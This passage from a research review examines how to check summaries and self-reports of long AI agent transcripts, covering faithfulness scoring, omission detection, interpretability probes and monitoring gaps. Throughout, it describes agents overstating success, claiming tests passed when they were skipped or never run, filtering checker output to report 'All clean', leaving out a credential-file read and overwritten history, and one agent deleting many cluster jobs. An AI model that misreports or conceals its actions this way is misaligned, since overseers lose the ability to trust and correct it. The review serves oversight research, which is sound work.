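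A model labelled only two of the main agent's 580 outputs as "Hypothesising". Pilditch and colleagues suggest that the agent may have formed few hypotheses, or that the model, which could give each output only one main label, may have missed them. A reviewer can check the two labelled outputs in minutes, but ruling out missed hypotheses would mean reading many of the other 578.

Much more could go missing in the sub-agents' work. The timeline follows the main agent's turns, and the built-in scanner labels each sub-agent by the job the main agent gave it, which may differ from what it did. If a sub-agent told to check citations also deleted some files, it would still appear as a citation checker. An extra scanner recovered part of this activity by tracing shared files. It found 922 cases in which one session read a file that another had written, but the purpose of 558 remained unclear. It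 also missed exchanges through direct messages and some shell commands.

The study demonstrates a way of working. It doesn't measure whether reviewers who use Transect reach more accurate conclusions.

### Labels from code and labels from models

Transect separates facts recorded in the transcript from interpretations of it. Code can extract the facts, such as when the operator sent a message or how many tokens a step used, while a model has to supply the interpretations, such as whether the agent was debugging or reflecting.

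Code can give wrong results if the log is incomplete or the code overlooks a case, as it did with the shell commands. But the same code gives the same answer every time, and a reviewer can see exactly what it looked for. In the payments run, code could apply the written list, and would detect the missing integration test by finding no command that runs it. Only a model or a person could judge whether the agent had a good reason to open the credential file, and their answer would depend on how the question is worded and how much of the surrounding transcript they see.

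One way to check a model's labels is to ask for them more than once. Pilditch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 label every output five times, and all five labels for the type of research activity matched in 81.7% of cases. Disagreement shows which labels to distrust, but agreement is much weaker evidence that a label is right. A model with the wrong idea of what counts as hypothesising can apply it consistently every time, and several different models may share the same wrong idea. Pilditch and colleagues stress that agreement between judges does not establish validity. Doing so would take labels from people working independently, which the case study didn't have. Its judge was also the same model that powered the agent, so the two could easily have had the same blind spots.

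A related method involves people earlier. *From Scores to Process Evidence*, the abstract of a 2026 ICML keynote, describes Automated Information Triage, a method and review interface for long test runs. Before a run is condensed, experts decide what the test is meant to show, what would count as success, which milestones and files matter, and how to grade them. Scanners, analysis of the files the agent produced, and model judges then assemble an account of the run, with its key decision points and links to the source. The abstract reports no measurements, and it lists as open questions whether the signals are valid and how well they carry over to other tasks.

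### Asking the transcript questions

After reading a summary, a reviewer often wants to look into something further. Docent, a tool from the research group Transluce, lets people use a model to investigate collections of transcripts. In an early demonstration, Transluce used it to find that a cybersecurity benchmark was missing software packages an agent had tried to use. Adding them raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%.

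Asking the model questions can recover details that a summary dropped, because the model goes back to the original transcript. But a developer who has read only the agent's self-report won't think to ask about the credential file, so questioning works best after another method has raised suspicion.

Users can also have a coding agent carry out the whole investigation, but that agent's work then needs checking too. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) warns that such an agent may misread the data or choose misleading examples, and that its final answer won't show this. An analysis plan sets out the work in advance. Query steps select and group transcripts with a database search. Reading steps give a model the selected material and written instructions, and the model returns a summary or a score with citations to specific passages. Users can inspect the plan before approving it and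 check the citations afterwards. They can also turn off manual approval, which saves time but means no one looks at the method before it runs.

In one demonstration, a coding agent wrote a plan to find cheating on SWE-rebench, a software engineering benchmark. The query selected 200 runs that had solved their tasks, and GPT-5.5 scored each from 1 to 10 for suspicious behaviour. Transluce found instances of cheating in about 15 minutes. Selecting only solved runs makes sense for checking whether the benchmark scores are deserved, but not for measuring how often agents try to cheat, because it leaves out every attempt that failed.

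Mistakes in selection are easy to overlook because there are no citations to check for a transcript that no model read. For example, Anthropic reported that an agentic search through roughly 141,000 of its own transcripts had missed a relevant set.

### Compression into vectors

All these methods produce readable text or labels. Hong and colleagues' system, TRACE, instead compresses a transcript into 16 vectors, the lists of numbers that language models use internally to represent text.

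One model, the compressor, reads the whole transcript followed by 16 extra slots. Each slot can draw on any part of the transcript, and the final values in the slots are the vectors. A second model, the reader, receives the vectors and the full transcript and estimates the probability that the run was unsafe. Training uses transcripts that people or earlier systems have marked safe or unsafe, and adjusts the slots to make the reader's estimates more accurate, so the vectors come to hold whatever helps predict that label. The reader still needs the original transcript because 16 vectors can't hold every detail. TRACE therefore helps a model find the evidence but doesn't reduce how much it has to read.

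Hong and colleagues tested TRACE with four underlying models on three agent-safety benchmarks. It was the most accurate method in every combination, by up to 12.6 percentage points over strong alternatives. On R-Judge, where transcripts average only two or three turns, it beat ordinary fine-tuning by 0.8 to 2.9 points. Removing the vectors cut accuracy on R-Judge from 93.4% to 47.9%. This drop isn't decisive, because training had changed little in the reader apart from its final layer, so a reader without the vectors had hardly learned the task.

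The length test is more relevant to long transcripts. As the text grew from almost nothing to more than 8,000 words, TRACE's score fell from 79% to 76%. The score of MAGE, a system that keeps a running text memory of 512 tokens, fell from 78% to 55%. Hong and colleagues attribute the gap to timing, because MAGE has to select what to keep before the significance of an early detail is clear, while TRACE compresses the text only after processing all of it.

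The explanation is plausible, but the test probably exaggerates the difference. It put the most relevant paragraphs first and the least relevant last, so a small running memory had to keep the important material through thousands of less relevant words. Also, 8,000 words is short for an agent transcript. A run of several million tokens wouldn't fit into either of TRACE's models at once, so someone would have to split it, which would again scatter the evidence across pieces.

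Reviewers can't read the vectors. TRACE could help a monitor decide which transcripts to send to a person, but that person would get only a probability and would still need a summary or timeline of what the agent did to act on it.

### Gaps in the record

A summary can't recover what is missing from the transcript. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an incident in which an agent deleted a large number of jobs on one of Anthropic's computing clusters. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because no monitoring record exists. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

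Smaller gaps occur in transcripts that otherwise look complete. A log may omit a tool failure, making the agent's next action seem to have no cause. Pilditch and colleagues suggest adding such events to future logs. In the payments run, a record of which files each command changed would help the developer work out what the agent overwrote, even if the summarizer had described the overwriting as tidying up.

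## Checking whether what a summary says is true

A summary is faithful if the transcript supports every claim in it. A summary that describes the overwritten history as tidying up makes a false claim, as anyone who finds the command in the transcript can see. But the command is hard to find among 600 actions, so checkers, whether people or models, test a summary one claim at a time.

### One claim at a time

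The checker splits the summary into single claims, finds the passages that bear on each one, and judges the claim supported, contradicted or unsupported. The usual score is:

supported share = supported claims ÷ all claims

Suppose a summarizer wrote this about the payments run: "The agent resolved a version conflict in about 40 minutes. It then ran the full test suite, and every test passed. The service is ready to go back into use."

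| Claim | Evidence in the transcript | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent resolved a version conflict | The error stops after the version change | Supported |
| This took about 40 minutes | Times of the actions | Supported |
| The agent ran the full test suite | One test marked as skipped, no command for the integration test | Contradicted |
| Every test passed | Test output listing one test as skipped | Contradicted |
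| The service is ready for use | None | Unsupported |

Two of the five claims are supported, or 40%. Concluding that nothing supports a claim takes the most work, because the checker has to search the whole transcript first. If the search misses the right passage, a true claim will look unsupported.

The score also depends on how the checker splits the text. Treating the first sentence as one claim would lower the score to 25% for the same summary. Models differ a lot in how they split text. When *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) had several models list the factual claims in articles, GPT-4o averaged about 22 per article and Gemma-27b about 14. Scores from two checkers are comparable only if both split the text the same way.

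Early checkers worked on whole sentences. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) introduced a model called FactCC. The researchers had no large set of human labels to train it on, so they made their own examples from news articles. They made true sentences false by swapping a name, number or pronoun, or adding a "not", and reworded true ones by translating them into another language and back. FactCC scored 74% on real summaries, on a measure that gives true and false sentences equal weight. Models trained on standard datasets for logical inference or fact-checking scored about 52%, barely better than guessing. A second version of FactCC also highlighted the supporting passage and the suspect words so that a person could check its result.

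FactCC's training covered only the errors its makers knew how to produce. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, had people label the errors in 2,250 real summaries, and 60% contained at least one. Their seven error types include wrong dates, information absent from the source, and false links between events. The better models of the time made fewer mistakes within a statement but still had trouble with the links between statements. Those links matter in a transcript, where running the tests before changing the code is very different from running them afterward. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reports that newer language models still introduce subtle distortions, including shifted quantities, reversed causes and reordered events.

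*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) checks individual facts rather than whole sentences, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. It scores biographies by the share of their facts that Wikipedia supports, and the ChatGPT of the time got 58%. The paper also states three assumptions behind the score, all of which are harder to meet with agent transcripts.

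Scoring a summary by the percentage of its claims that the source supports assumes that nobody could dispute whether a claim is supported, but developers could easily disagree about whether a service is "ready". It also assumes that every claim matters equally. A summary with 19 true claims about a dependency and one false claim that the integration test passed would score 95%, so a reviewer needs the list of failed claims more than the percentage.

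The third is that the source doesn't contradict itself. In a transcript, the agent's comments can disagree with the tool results. If the agent says that all the tests pass when the tool results show failures, a checker that accepts any line as evidence will find support for the false claim. Checkers should therefore give tool results more weight than the agent's comments. The summarizer also shouldn't silently correct the agent, since a reviewer may want to know that it made a false statement. Similarly, annotators using the labelling guide in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) judge whether a summary of a document changed, weakened, corrected or avoided the source's claim, even if the claim was false.

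### Error rates and human labels

A model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries with content the source doesn't support, and published rates vary widely with the test. *HalluLens* (2025) reports a rate of 1.5% for GPT-4o in December 2024, on a test run by the company Vectara. A version of the same model had a rate of 15.85% on a later test, FaithJudge. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives rates for 12 models, from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B.

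The two tests measure slightly different things. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) explains that FaithJudge also covers question answering and turning data into prose, and that it counts invalid responses as failures. Its judge is a model that sees other models' answers to the same task, with the errors already marked. All 12 models tested date from 2024 or 2025, and Vectara has since built a harder test for models of GPT-5's generation. These rates are weak evidence of how often a current model would misdescribe an agent transcript.

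Unsupported claims may be a bigger problem in summaries than contradictions. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), an annotator scored 51 pairs of clinical trial summaries from 1 to 3 on six aspects of faithfulness. The summaries did worst on unsupported claims, averaging 1.55, compared with 2.29 for factual accuracy. This is one person's judgement on a small sample, but it suggests that checking only for contradictions will miss many unsupported claims.

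Researchers usually rate an automatic checker by how often it agrees with people, which makes sense only if the people are right. Most benchmarks have a single human label for a whole summary, and by the official rule one unsupported sentence makes the summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether annotators follow that rule. They had five models judge every sentence in four benchmarks, then combined the verdicts both by the strict rule and by averaging. The human labels matched the average better than the strict rule for all five models on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. Annotators apparently tend to pass a summary when most of it is right.

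They then looked at summaries that people had passed but in which all five models had flagged the same sentence or sentences. In a manual review of 78 such sentences, 61 were unfaithful. A checker can therefore agree with people more often by being as lenient as they are. Labelling each claim separately should help, although the same study found signs of averaging within single sentences too.

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) also found problems with the original human labels. In about 9% of cases, two models agreed with each other but disagreed with the original label. When two people reviewed a sample of these cases, their new labels were much closer to the models' answers. The method somewhat favours the models because nobody reviewed the cases where both models agreed with the original label, and all three could have been wrong in those cases.

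### Claims broader than the evidence

A summary can also mislead by stating a result more broadly than the source. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They checked whether the summaries dropped the limits on whom a result applied to, changed past tense to present, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

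One trial concluded that dulaglutide, given once a week at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A model's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. The summary left out the doses, the placebo and the time limit, and added a claim about safety.

When simply asked to summarize 100 medical abstracts, ChatGPT-4o broadened the conclusion in 48% of cases, Llama 3.3 70B in 71% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 14%. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies mostly made this worse. ChatGPT-4o's rate rose to 61% and DeepSeek's from 29% to 67%, though Claude's fell to 8%. In a separate comparison on full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in models' summaries as in human experts'.

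Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the people who rate answers during training may prefer confident, widely applicable ones. *Generics in science communication* (2026) raises another possibility, that training models to trust scientific sources makes them less sceptical of sweeping claims. The models in the 2025 study are now old, and some of the changes it counts are slight, such as replacing "was associated" with "is associated". But a change of tense can matter a lot in reports on software. A summary that changes "the tests passed" to "the service works" turns a result about one version at one time into a claim about whatever is running now.

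### What agent work adds

Unlike someone summarizing a scientific article, an agent keeps changing the thing it reports on. A checker therefore has to establish which version a result belongs to and what state the system was in at the time. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". A health check had succeeded on the previous version, but the new one hadn't started. A checker that searched the transcript for a successful health check would have passed the claim.

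In another case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong copy of the repository, so the user's pull request (a proposed change awaiting review) still lacked the work. The work was added only after the user questioned the report. A third agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that it should start normally, but it hung the next time the user tried it. Yang and colleagues suggest the agent should have reported that the plugin started with the stand-in and that startup in the real program still had to be checked.

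Sometimes the agent itself has filtered the evidence. One agent ran a code checker but kept only the lines containing the word "Checked", then reported "All clean". The remaining line showed only that the check had run and applied no fixes. The code could still have errors, and a later check found one.

To study such claims systematically, Yang and colleagues began with sessions in SWE-chat in which a user had challenged a report and the agent had admitted the problem. They sorted 339 disputed claims into eleven subtypes within four categories:

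| Category | What the report got wrong | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations (45) | A quantity | 11 |
| | Whether or when an action happened, or what it changed | 13 |
| | The outcome of a check | 21 |
| Misattributed evidence (28) | Where information came from | 3 |
| | Which feature, service or other object the work applied to | 13 |
| | Which version or state the work applied to | 12 |
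| Overstated task success (235) | How complete the work was | 110 |
| | Whether it worked under the promised conditions | 71 |
| | Whether an intermediate result proved that something worked | 56 |
| Faulty technical explanations (42) | The cause of a problem | 25 |
| | A rule about how a tool or program behaves | 17 |

Some claims belong to more than one subtype, so the counts add up to more than 339. The agent overstated its success in 69.3% of the claims, and in many of those it had done real work. These proportions cover only problems that a user noticed and the agent admitted. Users may notice an unfinished feature far more often than a wrong explanation of a bug. Yang and colleagues also left out 56 claims because they couldn't tell from the records what had happened.

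Sorting out a case took the user an average of 4.3 more turns, and the agent spent an average of 12.71 minutes on replies and tool calls, according to the logs. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.57 minutes. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in other sessions, though some of that dissatisfaction was probably about software that still didn't work.

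Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of 435 reports (37.24%) in a separate random sample, which didn't depend on anyone complaining. Of those 162 reports, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more. One researcher labelled the reports and another verified the labels, so the second judgement wasn't independent. The sessions came from public projects whose developers had chosen to share their logs, and company code may differ.

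### How well a checker can do

Yang and colleagues also built an automatic checker, FaithDetector, from GPT-6 Astra and their list of error types. It reads the report and the transcript up to that point, picks out the claims it can check, and returns a verdict on each with the evidence and a reason. It doesn't see the user's later complaints. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

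They scored both on 2,356 claims from 409 reports. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims.

| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| Recall on unfaithful claims | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Precision on unfaithful claims | 90.93% | 78.75% |

FaithDetector's macro-F1 is 12.64 percentage points higher than the plain request's, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.71 to 15.49. Most of the gain comes from recall. FaithDetector missed about one in eight unfaithful claims, compared with about two in five for the plain request. The wording of the plain request may explain part of the difference, since a model asked to find "any" unfaithful claims may stop after the obvious ones. The experiment doesn't show how much the list of error types contributed.

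In one report, an agent said it had built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls down, but the code had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector caught the difference and the plain request didn't. FaithDetector also raised a false alarm over a claim that an installation command had created a certain file. The annotators accepted the claim because the file hadn't existed before, the command had succeeded, and the command normally creates that file. FaithDetector flagged it because no later step confirmed that the file was there. If a checker requires that much proof for routine effects, reviewers will waste time on its flags.

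Precision would also fall if agents became more honest. The published figures imply that about one claim in five was unfaithful and that FaithDetector wrongly flagged 2.2% of the faithful ones. If one claim in 50 were unfaithful, the same error rates would give a precision of about 44%. Yang and colleagues warn that their labels may share some of the detector's errors, and they recommend using the detector to support a reviewer who makes the final decision.

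### Signals inside the model

In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) use the agent's internal activity to look for false reports, instead of comparing claims with evidence. They call a report unfaithful if it claims or strongly implies that the agent completed the task as required, but the transcript doesn't support that conclusion. A report that admits failure is faithful, and so is one that tells the user the agent used a substitute source.

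The researchers collected 3,210 runs from three small open models. Some tasks were solvable, and others were impossible because the file for the task was unreadable, irrelevant or couldn't be downloaded. Human annotators judged the final reports on the impossible tasks and found 940 of them unfaithful.

The detector is a probe, a simple statistical formula that turns a model's internal vectors into a risk score between 0 and 1. It combines vectors from the first step, the last few steps before the report, and the moment just before the model writes it. The probe can also score a run in progress, and unfaithful runs tended to score higher well before the end.

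The probe's F1 was 0.79 to 0.80 across the three models, compared with 0.70 to 0.77 for the best alternative, which was to have DeepSeek-V3.2 read the transcripts. The probe's AUC was also higher, at 0.91 to 0.93 compared with 0.83 to 0.84. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen unfaithful run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen faithful one. Stronger judges now exist, and the probe may not outperform them. DeepSeek-V3.2 did about as well with the last 30% of a transcript as with all of it, perhaps because the evidence of failure tends to come late.

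A probe could score fairly well on this dataset just by recognizing impossible tasks, since every unfaithful report came from one. Flagging only the impossible tasks would give an F1 of about 0.69 and an AUC of about 0.82 across the whole dataset. The actual results are clearly better, so the probe also seems to detect something about the upcoming report, but the margin is smaller than it appears from the raw scores.

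Xu and colleagues also used the probe to correct reports. When the risk passed 0.5, the software told the agent to check its evidence and admit any gaps. This cut the rate of unfaithful reports by an average of 40.6 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B, under instructions not to give up, the rate fell from 80.9% to 19.7%. However, they tested the correction only on impossible tasks, so the results don't show whether it would also make agents deny finishing work they had completed.

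The probe needs access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give to outsiders, and each model needs its own probe. It can also fail badly on unfamiliar work. One model's probe did no better than chance on web research tasks that it hadn't trained on, until it received a few labelled examples. A reviewer who gets a risk score of 0.97 still has to find out what the agent did wrong.

### A report with no false claims

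The self-report in the payments example could pass all of these checks. Everything in it is true, so its supported share is 100%. FaithDetector's questions about versions and conditions wouldn't help, because the tests did run and "remaining" is accurate.

Xu and colleagues' definition comes closer. The agent never ran the integration test, so it didn't complete the task as required. But the definition counts a report as unfaithful only if it strongly implies that the work is complete, and this report doesn't mention the integration test or say that the job is done. A strict judge might fail it anyway. The developer would then learn that the task was unfinished, but not about the credential file or the overwritten history.

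Min and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures precision but not recall, so a model can score higher by stating fewer facts. An agent could likewise raise the share of its claims that are supported by deleting every sentence a checker might question. To detect what the agent left out, a checker has to start from the events in the transcript and look for each one in the report.

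## Finding what a summary leaves out

An omitted event is harder to catch than a false claim because the summary contains no sentence about it to check. Every summary also has to leave things out, so a checker must decide which events belonged in it before calling one missing.

Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where hospitals already use AI models to summarize long records. Omissions seem to be more common than false statements in these summaries. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of 147 AI-written summaries of patients' charts in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and five false statements.

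### Coverage and weighted coverage

Coverage is the share of the important events in a transcript that a summary mentions:

coverage = important events mentioned ÷ all important events

*FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) measures the completeness of news summaries, which is the share of an article's key facts that the summary conveys. People list the key facts, or a model does if no one is available, and a model then marks which ones the summary conveys. In the paper's example, a summary that conveys three of four key facts scores 75%. Copying out the whole article would score 100%, so the paper also measures conciseness, the share of the summary's sentences that convey at least one key fact.

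FineSurE counts every key fact equally. Weighted coverage counts each event by its importance:

weighted coverage = importance of the events mentioned ÷ importance of all the events

Suppose the list for the payments run contains all six events, with the importance values worked out earlier for that developer. A summarizer mentions the skipped test (B), the overwritten history (C), the dependency (E) and the passing tests (F), while the agent's self-report mentions only E and F.

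| | Events mentioned | Coverage | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | B, C, E, F | 4 of 6 (67%) | 13.1 of 27.1 (48%) |
| Self-report | E, F | 2 of 6 (33%) | 0.1 of 27.1 (0.4%) |

Under plain coverage, the self-report gets a third of the marks for two events that would hardly affect the developer's decision. Removing those events (E and F) from the list would fix this, but it would require a cutoff between important and unimportant events, which weights avoid. The weights are still rough. For example, accounting for the overlap between the skipped test and the missing integration test (D) raises the summary's score from 48% to 56%.

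A weighted average also lets several smaller mentions make up for one grave omission. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, describes work by Ismail and colleagues in which models' medical answers covered low-stakes administrative items well but often left out urgent ones, such as sending a patient to emergency care. It recommends that a missing safety-critical item cap the whole score. If omitting the credential file (A) capped the score at 30%, the summary above would score 30% however much else it covered.

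### Why models miss what is missing

All these scores depend on a checker that can tell when an event is missing, and models have long been poor at this. *Towards Understanding Omission in Dialogue Summarization* (Zou, Song and colleagues, 2022) compared models' summaries of chats, emails, meetings and customer-service exchanges with reference summaries, and marked the lines of dialogue whose content the models had left out. In one chat, a woman offers to ask a psychologist friend for advice, but the model's summary mentioned the friend without the profession.

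By this standard, at least 70% of the summaries from the better models omitted something. That figure includes both serious omissions and matters of taste, because any difference from the reference counted. The more lasting finding is that detectors trained on these labels reached an F1 of only about 0.5 and did worst on summaries from the best summarizers. One detector scored 0.56 on summaries from the weakest summarizer and 0.38 on those from one of the strongest. A good summarizer includes the obvious facts, so the ones it omits are hard for a detector to recognize too.

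*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find missing text without having to judge its importance. The researchers gave models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. A short computer program could answer perfectly. The models were all from early 2025 or before. The best had an average F1 of 71%, and none exceeded 40% on code changes. When three models had to find lines inserted from elsewhere instead, they scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on code.

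Fu and colleagues suggest that models miss deleted text because attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each piece of text to other pieces, has nothing to relate at a gap. Putting a visible marker at each gap raised three models' scores by an average of 42%, which supports this explanation. Scores also tended to fall when fewer lines were missing, so a single dropped event may be hard to find. Newer models may well do better on this test, but a summary is harder to check than a copy with deletions because it rewords everything and most of its omissions are deliberate.

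*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models are much better at deciding whether a given item belongs in a set than at listing the whole set. The largest model in one family had an F1 of 0.77 on judging and 0.48 on listing. When the researchers planted errors in answer keys, models caught wrong entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. After subtracting false alarms on correct keys, detection was 30 percentage points for wrong entries and 9 for missing ones, and the result for missing entries could be due to chance. Letting a model reason at length closed the gap between judging and listing when the prompt stated a simple rule for membership. No such rule defines what matters in a transcript, but a checker could still ask about one event at a time instead of asking whether anything is missing.

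### Listing the facts first

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested that approach in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using notes that AI models draft from recorded medical consultations. They built 500 pairs of notes. The notes in each pair were identical except that one had a known fact removed, or had something added or altered. A judge (a model prompted to read the consultation and a note and find faults) then scored both notes.

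The eight judge designs tested differed in their instructions, answer format and number of votes. When the fault was an addition or alteration, the judges ranked the flawed note below the matching sound note in 79% to 94% of pairs. When the fault was an omission, they did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Rewording the instructions, taking more votes and optimizing the prompt with software changed how often the judges flagged notes, but gave them no usable ability to tell good notes from bad. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) reports a similar result for medical chatbots. Adding examples to the prompt made judges more likely to call an answer incomplete, but their AUC stayed between 0.49 and 0.64.

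Changing the task helped more. Two of the methods Fox and colleagues tested first list the facts established in the consultation and then look for each one in the note:

| Method | Notes with omissions flagged | Sound notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Separate calls to list, grade and check the facts | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One long call that does everything | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Even the better method misses nearly two-thirds of the faulty notes. The comparison with the eight judges also isn't quite even, because the judges had to answer without reasoning first. Under the same restriction, the prompt for the single long call had performed about as badly as they did, so it needed to reason through its list before answering. A physician reviewed ten notes on which the separate-call method and the best ordinary judge disagreed, and sided with the separate-call method every time, but this physician co-wrote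 the paper.

Both methods failed when the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note, for instance when the examination section omitted a finding that the conclusion cited. This is probably the least harmful kind of omission, since a careful reader can still find the fact. Human reviewers may have a different weakness, since physicians in another study cited by Fox and colleagues caught only a quarter to a third of omissions and about the same share of false statements.

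A list of every fact in a 600-action transcript would be far too long, so the checker also needs to rank them. Lin and colleagues learned a ranking from clinicians' past choices. For 5,000 hospital admissions, they had a model mark which sentences in the record the clinician had included in their own summary, then trained a second, smaller model to predict those choices. Given a new AI-written summary, the smaller model picks the 100 sentences in the record that a clinician would be most likely to include, and a language model checks whether the summary covers each one.

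Two clinicians reviewed the top ten candidate omissions for each of 25 summaries. At least one clinician confirmed 56% of the system's candidates, compared with 33% when a language model ranked the sentences. Both clinicians confirmed only 28% of the system's candidates and 7% of the language model's. The review did not measure how many omissions the system missed, because that would have required reading about 580 sentences per admission. The clinicians also saw no control candidates, so they may have confirmed some omissions too readily.

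Agent transcripts have no comparable archive of expert-written summaries. Agents' self-reports are plentiful, but they rarely mention credential files, so a model trained to predict what agents mention would learn that these files rarely matter.

### Where the event falls

Where an event appears in a long text also affects whether a summary includes it. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (2024) found that summaries were less faithful to the middle of long documents than to the beginning and end. *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) found that, before extra training, every model it tested drew less evidence from the middle. In all but one of the collections, the reference summaries drew evenly on the whole document. Training on shuffled documents could reduce the bias, but it made the models' citations less reliable.

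Favouring the opening makes sense for news stories, which put the main facts first. *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization* (2024) notes that copying a news article's first few sentences can beat many summarizers, but that most other kinds of text follow this pattern little or not at all. Lin and colleagues found that a sentence's position in a medical record barely predicts whether a clinician would include it in a summary, with an AUC of 0.54. In mostly short dialogues, Zou and colleagues found omissions spread evenly throughout, so summarizers don't always neglect the middle.

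Important events can probably fall anywhere in an agent transcript. If the summarizer tends to leave out events in the middle, it is less likely to mention that the agent read a credential file at action 300 than at action 5. Developers can measure this by moving one planted event to different points in the same transcript and counting how often the summary mentions it at each point.

### What agents' own reports leave out

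Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured omission in real self-reports, using the 5,851 coding sessions in SWE-chat. A model listed the claims in each agent's final message. Fixed rules matched some claims to actions in the log, and a model handled most of the rest. Omission, the share of actions that no claim matched, averaged 0.906 across the 5,115 sessions with both a log and a usable report.

Much of that figure follows from the method. Each claim could match at most one action, and the median session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. A session with those numbers would score at least 0.93 no matter which actions the agent chose to mention.

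They also gave a model the self-report alone and asked it to reconstruct the log as a list of broad action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. These lists matched the real log poorly, with an average F1 of 0.20, so the model could recover little of what the agent did from the report. Even a perfect list would have helped a reviewer only so much, because "reading" could mean opening a credential file or a page of documentation.

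Reports were only slightly less complete when the work turned out badly. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the omission rate was 1.6 percentage points higher, after controlling for session length and the numbers of actions and claims. Nearly all reports omit a lot, so a reviewer can't treat omissions as a warning sign.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared each report with the plan the agent had stated earlier. They turned the plan, the log and the report into sequences of action types and calculated whether the report fitted the plan better than it fitted the log. Across the 2,327 sessions that had all three, reports did not generally fit one better than the other. But the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan, with a correlation of 0.55. An agent would fit this pattern if it planned to edit, test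 and publish, skipped the testing, and then reported doing all three steps.

The definitions guarantee some of that correlation. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so the report can't fit the plan better than it fits the log. Only agents that depart from their plans can score above zero. This makes the correlation weaker evidence than it looks, but it is still a good reason to show reviewers the log beside the report when an agent has departed from its plan.

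The researchers checked by hand the two steps that required a model to interpret text. The model passed on extracting plans, with an F1 of 0.81 against a target of 0.75 set beforehand. It failed on judging whether the log supported a claim. In a sample of 99 claims, the model judged 67% to be supported, while the person checking judged 36% to be. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.185, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One agent had reported "All tests pass" when the only commands it had run were text searches of the test files.

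Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore treat the model's estimate that 35.3% of claims lacked support as probably too low, and draw no other conclusions from it. The same lenient model helped match claims to actions for the omission score. They argue that its leniency there could only make reports look more complete than they were.

The main weakness of the omission score for a reviewer is that it counts every action equally. In the payments run, the self-report's two claims match at most two of the 600 actions, for an omission score of 99.7%. A report on the credential file, the skipped test, the overwritten history and the missing integration test would be far more useful, but it would still score 99.5%. It would match only three actions, because a test that was never written doesn't appear in the log. An agent could improve its score more by naming ten files it had opened routinely. The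 study doesn't report a separate omission rate for irreversible actions, so it can't show whether agents leave out serious actions more often than trivial ones.

### Testing for selective omission

Selective omission means leaving out one kind of event, such as the agent's misconduct, more often than equally notable events of other kinds. An overall omission rate can't reveal it, because a summarizer that omits 90% of events at random has the same rate as one that omits 90% of events, starting with the agent's misconduct.

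Planted events can separate the two. The tester adds an adverse event to some transcripts and a neutral event to others, has the summarizer condense them all, and calculates:

selective omission = omission rate for adverse events − omission rate for neutral events

The two kinds of event should match in length, position and rarity, because each could affect whether a summary mentions an event. If the adverse event is a single read of a credential file at action 300, a suitable neutral event is a single read of another file outside the project, such as a list of public holidays, at the same point. Without matching, a summarizer that just tends to omit short events in the middle of a transcript could appear to be hiding misconduct.

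Suppose a summarizer omits 60 of 100 adverse events and 35 of 100 neutral ones:

difference = 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25

standard error = √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 100 + 0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.068

95% interval = 0.25 ± 1.96 × 0.068 ≈ 0.12 to 0.38

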